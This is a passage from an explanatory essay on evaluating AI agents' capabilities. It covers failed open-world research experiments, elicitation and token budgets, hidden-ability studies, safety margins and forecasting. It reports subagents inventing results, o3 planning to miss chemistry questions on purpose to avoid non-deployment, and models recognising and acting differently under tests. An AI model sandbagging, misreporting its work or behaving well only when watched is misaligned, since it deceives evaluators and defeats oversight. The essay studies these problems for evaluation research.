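All three accounts also come from people whose employers sell AI models or coding tools. Outsiders found the faults in the compiler and the browser by inspecting the published code. They cannot inspect projects that failed and stayed private. Suppose 20 teams each attempt something with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If only successful teams publish, readers learn that the feat is possible but may greatly overestimate how often it works.

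### Two research papers that failed

Publishing negative results helps correct that impression. Kirgis and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on the App Store experiment, did so when the original authors rejected both research papers written by their agents. In this kind of test, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't find the answer online, and the judges have spent months on the same problem.

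Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to submitting AI-written papers to a conference because peer review is erratic. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated.

One of the two questions was whether researchers can break a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that sounds when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables less accurate. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

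The team intervened three times. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw, gave the agents another 24 hours when the first drafts fell short, and asked for a clearer rewrite because the drafts were nearly unreadable. If the agents had succeeded, this help would have made it harder to tell how much of the success was their own work. That is less of a problem here because they failed even with the help.

The agents' engineering was better than most of the team had expected. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time without trouble. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that the reviewers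 would at least weakly accept, but both papers fell well short of that standard.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' early approaches. They then seem, from the logs, to have gone wrong because they judged evidence poorly. They rejected their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the resulting failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

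The agents also responded poorly to criticism. Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its drafts, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents needed to redesign their experiments, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

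The agents also didn't start again when an approach was clearly failing. The agent designing the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It decided to argue that no such alarm could exist with more than 100 hours left. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

The agents seemed to take little account of time or money. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its AI reviewer had rejected it again. The agents also lost track of instructions as the run went on. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

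Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt in the logs to disguise bad results as good ones. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

### How much can two rejections prove?

Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence on their own, because they are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The logs provide stronger evidence, because similar mistakes appeared in both main runs, in two earlier pilot runs and in the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. These repeated mistakes help explain why the agents failed and make bad luck an unlikely explanation. They don't show that agents would fail on other kinds of research, especially where a program can score the results.

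The repeat also shows why open-world evaluations are a poor way to compare models. GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, while the Claude agents left most of theirs unspent. It also found real data to test its alarm on, whereas the Claude agents relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But it had a different scaffold and made only one attempt, so nobody can tell which differences came from the model. A fair comparison also gets harder with time, because the original paper on personas is now public and a later agent could look up its findings.

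The judges were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly into a runaway superintelligence. A negative result fits that view, and people who read long logs may notice the failures they expect. The team disagreed about the cause of the negative result. Some saw a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their early conclusions.

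To limit these biases, the team recruited collaborators with different expectations and published the reviews and survey responses. They withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of the two questions because the original paper was still unpublished, so outsiders can fully check the main evidence only for the other question.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that agents may speed up narrow, checkable research without causing explosive progress overall. They call the findings tentative, and the experiment can't show how long the agents' weaknesses will last. It also left out Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The result is best read as evidence about Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, not as a limit on what the best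 available model could do.

### Six recommendations and two remaining gaps

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. Each answers a different objection, at least in part.

| Recommendation | Objection it addresses |
|---|---|
| State what ability the test measures and what a success would imply | People may mistake a demonstration for a finished product |
| Record when, why and how people helped | Human help blurs credit |
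| Analyse the logs and publish them | A single result says little, and outsiders have to trust the testers |
| Monitor the agent in real time | Tests on live systems can harm outsiders |
| Carry out dry runs | A faulty set-up can spoil the only attempt |
| Report the cost | A large budget can make a result look more practical than it is |

In the App Store run, a second agent monitoring in real time might have flagged the invented phone number before Apple received it. The recommendation is only for a monitor that raises an alarm, but if an agent can do damage in seconds, the monitor would also need to be able to stop it. A sandbox is safer still when the task doesn't depend on real people or services.

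Cost reports also help readers judge whether more money would have changed the outcome. An agent that is still making progress when its budget runs out might succeed with a larger budget.

The recommendations don't make models comparable, because few evaluators can afford to repeat such long runs many times with each model.

Selective reporting is the other gap, because the log of a successful run doesn't show the failures that came before it. CRUX reduces the problem by planning regular tests and publishing failures as well as successes. Evaluators could go further by announcing each test before it starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials, and reporting every attempt. Readers would then know when a result was missing.

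## How can evaluators tell whether they have underestimated a model?

Even if evaluators reported every attempt, readers could not tell whether a failed agent lacked the ability or just the right tools. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, includes programs with buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these programs in the first tests. Google researchers then built Project Naptime, a scaffold in which the same model exploited 71% with one attempt each and all of them with several. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case to argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell when a test has drawn out everything a model can do.

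How much underestimating a model matters depends on the risk. For misuse, evaluators only need to get as much out of a model as attackers could. An AI system acting against its developers' intentions is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had drawn out.

### Five ways to get more out of a model

Techniques for improving a finished model help with different tasks, so their benefits are hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted these benefits into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to raise a model's score as much without the technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. They calculated these figures from other researchers' results and had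 little confidence in any single one. A technique that produces a gain on one benchmark also doesn't make the model better at everything, as more training usually would.

The cheapest technique is to improve the prompt, which can reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't use, perhaps because it misunderstood the task. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt produced a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, though less on others.

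Tools and scaffolds supply what a model lacks, such as exact arithmetic, memory or a way to test its own work. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation.

More computation per attempt gives an agent time to explore and to notice and fix mistakes. It can partly replace training, but inefficiently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of another model's computation needs about 25 times as much computation at run time to match its performance.

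Selecting the best of many attempts reveals abilities that a model shows only occasionally. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising. The pair outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model used without this selection step.

Further training can reduce a model's tendency to refuse requests, or give it practice in a kind of work it has rarely seen. It typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model solved 2.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark on the first attempt, and 7.7% after further training on such tasks. The original version still solved fewer tasks when both versions had five attempts, so evaluators who relied only on repeated sampling would have missed much of what training could add.

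Training may also teach a new ability instead of revealing an old one. This makes little difference to someone assessing misuse, because an attacker who can train the model benefits either way. It matters more to someone assessing what people will get from the model as sold.

Developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools, so an ordinary test already includes part of the gains from 2023. Evaluators therefore can't simply add those gains to the abilities of current models. Recent measurements deal mainly with the number of tokens an agent may use.

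### Is the score still rising when the budget runs out?

Evaluators can plot the score against the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the budget was too small to show the model's full ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let agents submit answers repeatedly and had them summarise earlier work when it no longer fitted in memory. They kept the techniques simple, so their results are lower bounds on what the models can do.

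| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

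The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. The gains in software were small partly because testers already use large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, from a lower starting point, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget.

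To judge whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the largest budget B with the score at half that budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀(2).

The result, g, is the number of percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold larger budget if the curve kept its slope. A model that goes from 40% to 43% when its budget doubles has a g of about 10. The paper treats a g below 1 as weak growth. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's separate cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

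AISI found that models solved about 8% of those tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's tests of seven models on longer simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues examined a newer version, which levelled off before that limit on one simulation after completing most but not all of the steps on average.

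Small token budgets cause evaluators to underestimate models most on long tasks. AISI combined 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Evaluators who keep a small limit for consistency may underestimate both models' current capability and how fast it is improving.

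A model that fails after running out of tokens may not have done better with a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but a much larger budget brought almost no improvement. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, while extra money made no meaningful difference on a test of defensive work. Evaluators can therefore judge better whether they have underestimated a model by measuring how much its success rises with budget than by counting the runs that hit the limit.

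A flat curve can also mislead, because it shows results for only one scaffold and one set of rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. Few people who ask an expert question can get that feedback, though attackers can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

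### Hiding an ability and trying to find it

Evaluators normally don't know a model's true ability, so they cannot measure how much of it their tests missed. Researchers get around this by hiding a known ability in a model, then testing whether the usual methods recover it. Chemists similarly check their instruments by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample.

Evaluators can test their methods on a model whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and it could also recover abilities in areas the demonstrations didn't cover. Reinforcement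 learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations, often worked too, though less reliably.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting still recovered hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests. But when the hidden ability was writing code, only further training recovered it from the most resistant models, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have missed it.

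In December 2025 AISI researchers published a harder version, in which the investigators did not know which models were deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, because a good imitation of a weaker model looks just like a weaker model. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement after training didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

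These experiments give evaluators a rough measure of how well their methods work. If a team recovers 18 of 20 planted abilities, it has some reason to expect that it would find most real ones of a similar kind. The comparison is weakest for abilities beyond those of human experts. Researchers could demonstrate or score all the planted abilities, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write training examples for a type of attack that no human has discovered. An ability that researchers suppressed with brief training may also be easier to bring out than one the model has never shown.

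### Models that recognise tests

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, without anyone having trained it to. To do this, it needs some sign that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of independent experts, concluded that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

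A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily fail it on purpose. Most evidence of deliberate failure comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, described a case in which OpenAI's o3 read in a document that models with high scores on a chemistry test would not be deployed. In its written reasoning, o3 then planned to get some of the questions wrong. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

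*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, stated that spontaneous sandbagging did not yet appear to be a significant risk. The report's examples date from early 2025, before most of the evidence above. Some developers had already begun to check for sandbagging by comparing a model's answers and examining its reasoning. The report also advises developers to investigate when a model scores much lower than expected, because the cause may lie in either the test or the model.

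A success is good evidence of a capability even when evaluators distrust the model, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a computer it is unable to break into. Evaluators only have to rule out cheating, such as looking up the solution. A failure has many more possible explanations. For example, the model may have recognized the test and deliberately given a wrong answer, which becomes harder to rule out as models improve.

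Test recognition also affects measurements of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that the model may have behaved well because it recognised them as tests (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

### Acting before the limit

Since evaluators cannot rule out underestimation, developers can leave a margin for error by acting when a model reaches a lower level of ability than the one they fear. For example, under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective training computation, a measure that also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level so that a dangerous model would need at least six times as much effective computation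 as a model that had just reached that level.

If a model falls just short of the warning level, it may have four times the effective computation by the next test. With a sixfold buffer, that leaves a factor of 1.5 (6/4) for everything the evaluators missed. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed increased effective computation more than fivefold, so one good scaffold could have used up the whole margin, at least for the tasks it helped with. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch such improvements, and later versions of its policy relied on an implicit buffer, according to Barnett and Thiergart.

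The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs critical capability levels with early-warning evaluations. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set low enough to give notice that a model may reach the critical level before the next tests. In June 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. The model had not reached the critical level, but Google DeepMind thought a later version might do so within months and began to prepare. An early warning should work this way, but the outcome doesn't show whether the threshold was low enough to allow for weak elicitation.

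The Frontier Model Forum describes similar practices across the industry. Developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse, for testing only. Some treat a result as valid for a limited time, because users often find better prompts and tools in the months after a release. They also track simple benchmark scores during training and test more thoroughly when those scores jump, but judging a finished model from an early snapshot is still unreliable.

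A margin only helps if milder abilities appear well before dangerous ones. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this can fail if the gap is so small that a model crosses it between two tests, or if the same improvement produces both abilities together. A better scaffold could suddenly produce both without any change to the model.

### How weak tests delay a warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how long such a crossing might go unnoticed. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that tests never raise a false alarm. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. The sensitivity r(y) describes how densely effective tests cover the scale around level y. If the true level has risen from the threshold y* to y, the probability that no test has revealed the crossing is

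exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

For a constant sensitivity r, this is e^(−r(y − y*)).

In their main illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI advances by one level per period. Their results imply sensitivities of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing. When evaluators detect that AI has crossed the threshold, they do so after an average of half a period with strong testing and 1.5 periods with weak testing. Weak testing has an 8% chance (e^(−2.5)) of missing the crossing altogether.

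Evaluators are much more likely to miss the crossing if they have few tests for levels well above the threshold. When sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing it rises to 41% with weak testing and 9% with strong testing. Tests beyond the threshold therefore give evaluators a second chance to notice what earlier tests missed. But if evaluators neglect the lower levels, they see no trend towards the threshold and may be unprepared when a model crosses it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests of more severe abilities.

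If one period is three months, the average delay is six weeks with strong testing and four and a half months with weak testing. AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. With weak testing, the delay could therefore last for most or all of the time before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

The testing schedule has a similar effect, which a simpler calculation shows. If evaluators test every T months, and each round detects an existing ability with probability d, the average delay after the ability appears is

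T × (1/d − 1/2).

With tests every six months and a 50% chance that each test detects the capability, the delay before detection averages nine months. Testing every three months halves the delay to four and a half months. Keeping the six-month schedule but raising the detection probability to 90% cuts it to about 3.7 months, so better elicitation can shorten the delay more than testing twice as often does.

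This calculation assumes that each round is a fresh chance to find the ability, but evaluators who use the same inadequate scaffold every time may fail every time. Bova and colleagues assume the opposite, that old tests keep giving the same results and only tests at newly reached levels add information. Real evaluations fall somewhere in between. Bova and colleagues did not estimate the sensitivity of any actual test, which they consider difficult, so their work explains how delays arise but does not measure how long they last in practice. Experiments with hidden abilities could supply some of the missing data.

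### What outside evaluators can't try

Outside evaluators often have less access to a model than its developer does. With what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, evaluators can ask questions and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal data and train the model on their own examples. White-box access gives them full access, including to the model's internal activity as it works.

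Evaluators with only black-box access cannot train the model further, which was the method that worked best in the hidden-ability experiments. Those who must use the commercial version before release, or who get no access until after release, also face filters that block dangerous requests and limits on how many questions they may ask. A low score may then reflect those restrictions more than the model's ability.

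Evaluators also need enough time to tell whether they have underestimated a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but cannot build a scaffold for the new model, design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Evaluators need these steps to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the capability.

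Evaluators can partly check whether they have underestimated a model if the developer tells them what its own tests found. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance helps guard against a gross underestimate, but outsiders cannot verify it without seeing those results.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can train a model or inspect its internals could leak trade secrets or ways around its safeguards, and helping outsiders takes staff time. A longer test may delay a release, or the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the released version. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces, on-site testing and confidentiality agreements could deal with most of these problems.

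After release, users have as long as they like to find better prompts and tools. Their advantage over evaluators is greatest with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. If an outside evaluator had only a few days of black-box access to such a model and found no dangerous ability, that is weak evidence that users won't eventually find one.

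## Can a capability be forecast before anyone has demonstrated it?

Even the best elicitation shows only what an existing model can do. A forecast made before any model can do a task would give people more time to prepare, which matters most when preparations take longer than the gap between one model and the next. Researchers have tried extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones, training a current model on the task to see whether the ability is near, estimating the rate of rare successes from large samples, and asking people who follow the field.

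Abilities that seem to appear overnight are a problem for all four. Some of these jumps come from the way people keep score.

### Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent completes each step with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes the whole task with probability p^10.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
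|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a task has ten independent steps, an agent that improves from 50% to 70% on each step raises its chance of finishing the task from only 0.1% to 2.8%. Improving from 70% to 90% on each step raises that chance to 35%, so steady progress can look sudden on a benchmark that counts only finished tasks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed that several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly improved smoothly when scored with partial credit.

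Evaluators can therefore get earlier notice by recording how many steps an agent completes or by making more attempts. With a 50% success rate per step, they would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing one success, but at 70% they would need only about 25.

The jump still matters when tests give partial credit, because someone who needs a working program gains nothing from nine correct steps out of ten. Some jumps are also real. If an agent cannot do one of the steps, its success rate stays at zero however much it improves at the other nine, and a new tool that supplies the missing step could raise the rate within a day.

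### Extrapolating from weaker models

Developers can forecast quite accurately how a model's general error in predicting text will fall as they use more computation for training, but forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. Studying this usually requires training many models of different sizes, which few researchers can afford.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the expense by using about 100 models that others had already released. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few numbers can describe most of the differences between models. In the simplest version, a single number S stands for general capability, and within one family of models it grows with the logarithm of the training computation C:

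S = θ · log C + ν.

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, then converts S into a score on a particular task. On a standard sigmoid, one extra unit of S raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 88% only to 95%.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and compared the predictions with the results of stronger ones. Several supposedly sudden abilities followed a smooth curve and were predictable from small models. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

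Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, point out two weaknesses. Forecasters must first run several benchmarks on each new family of models, and a forecast based on one family's training computation tends to be too low because it leaves out later improvements in algorithms. They also cite work by David Owen, who found that researchers could predict average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual ones. This seriously limits early warning, because a government worried about attacks on power stations learns little from a forecast of average performance.

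The method also needs some successes. If every model scores zero on a task, many curves fit the data equally well but differ in when they show the score starting to rise.

### Training a current model on the task

A model that does no better than chance may be just short of an ability or nowhere near it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on the task itself. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a lower level of general ability than models that saw only a few examples in their prompts. Snell and colleagues measured how the amount of fine-tuning data shifted the point at which the ability appeared, and used the pattern to predict when models would succeed without fine-tuning.

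The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks covering exam questions, grade-school mathematics, common-sense questions and judgements about grammar. They made their predictions using only small models, and could check them because larger models could already do all four tasks. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation had gained the ability.

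Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take about 18 months, or less if algorithms also improve. That much notice would be useful, but it was possible only in some cases. The tasks were also short questions with known answers and plenty of examples to train on. Few such examples exist for a task like a two-week software project.

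### Rare successes in large samples

A model that never does something in a few thousand tests may still do it once in a million requests, and a popular product handles far more requests than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks before release. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the behaviour being tested. This probability is negligible for most queries, so the risk comes mainly from the few most likely to produce the behaviour. The method uses extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

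Suppose that the most effective of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most effective of 1,000 has one of one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has risen from −13.8 to −9.2, a third of the way to zero. If every further tenfold increase in queries closes a third of the remaining gap, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. At least one user could then easily trigger a behaviour that looked almost impossible in testing.

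Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries. The forecasts predicted several kinds of harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

The method assumes that the test queries resemble those that users will send. Developers can take test queries from records of earlier use or from a small trial release, but an attacker who keeps refining a prompt will find effective queries faster than ordinary users do. The rarest cases may also follow a different pattern from those in the sample. As a safeguard, Jones and colleagues suggest that developers update the forecast during use to see how much longer a product can run at low risk.

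These forecasts apply to one model used at a larger scale, so they don't predict what its successor will do. A high estimate is still a reason to expect the next model to succeed more often, since training can make rare successes more frequent.

### Predicting the scores of January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in February 2025 that are now old enough to check. They first compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The method they chose predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, from its release date. It then uses a sigmoid to convert the rating into a benchmark score. In the comparison, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the release date. However, some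 of those tests covered only two months ahead, while the new forecasts covered almost a year.

The forecasters made separate predictions for weak and strong elicitation because the gap in results between them was already large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold for that model.

| Benchmark | Forecast, weak elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation | Reported results by January 2026 |
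|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 74% with a minimal scaffold, 80% to 82% at best |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | About 80% |

The results come from different scaffolds and budgets, so the comparison is approximate. The creators of SWE-bench recorded the 74% score for Claude Opus 4.5 in the minimal scaffold they use for every model, while developers reported the higher scores themselves. On this evidence, the forecast for strong elicitation on SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high, well within the typical error. The forecast for weak elicitation was about 20 points too low, and both Cybench forecasts were also too low.

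Pimpale and colleagues had given reasons to expect errors in this direction. Nearly all their data predated reasoning models, and little work had gone into eliciting performance on Cybench. Developers then trained models to reason and use tools, which made a simple scaffold much less of a handicap. Pimpale and colleagues had treated the gap between weak and strong elicitation as lasting, but most of it closed within a year on software tasks.

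Faults in the benchmark make the one forecast that came close harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 (16% of the benchmark), had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. In that case, no model could have honestly reached the forecast of 87%, which came from a curve that could rise to 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push scores up. The forecast was fairly close to the published score, but it is less clear how well that score measured programming ability.

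The forecast dates were very uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with strong elicitation (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027), and in January 2028 with weak elicitation. Their central forecast for agents matching experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for most planning.

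### The record of expert forecasters

People can account for things that no curve includes, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) to forecast AI progress. The specialists put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In 2026 the institute found that the median expert on its newer panel had again predicted slower progress than occurred.

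Forecasters who expected very rapid progress have made the opposite mistake. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over all coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, further data had raised the preliminary figure to 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, but they considered this a worse indicator.

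The group's dates have moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 at the beginning of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed, and coding agents had become much more popular. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

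In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. By August the group preferred to extrapolate uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, because an uplift of one means no benefit. An increase from 1.5 to 5, for example, would take three doublings. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but much of the data comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

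Knowing the technology well doesn't always help people predict where it will fail. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, so an institution that relied on their forecast would have prepared for the wrong weakness.

### Forecasting common use

All of these forecasts concern what the best systems can do. A forecast that a capability will be demonstrated comes true when one agent succeeds once, whatever the cost. Forecasting common use also requires predicting prices, access, reliability and the decisions of many organisations.

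The delay between a capability's first demonstration and its common use can easily be more uncertain than the date of the demonstration. Suppose forecasters expect the demonstration in one year, with a standard deviation of six months, and common use three years after that, with a standard deviation of two years. If the errors are independent, the expected date of common use is four years away, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²), or 2.06 years. Even a perfect forecast of the demonstration would reduce that standard deviation only to two years. An institution that cares mainly about common use would gain far more from better estimates of the delay than from better forecasts of the next benchmark score.

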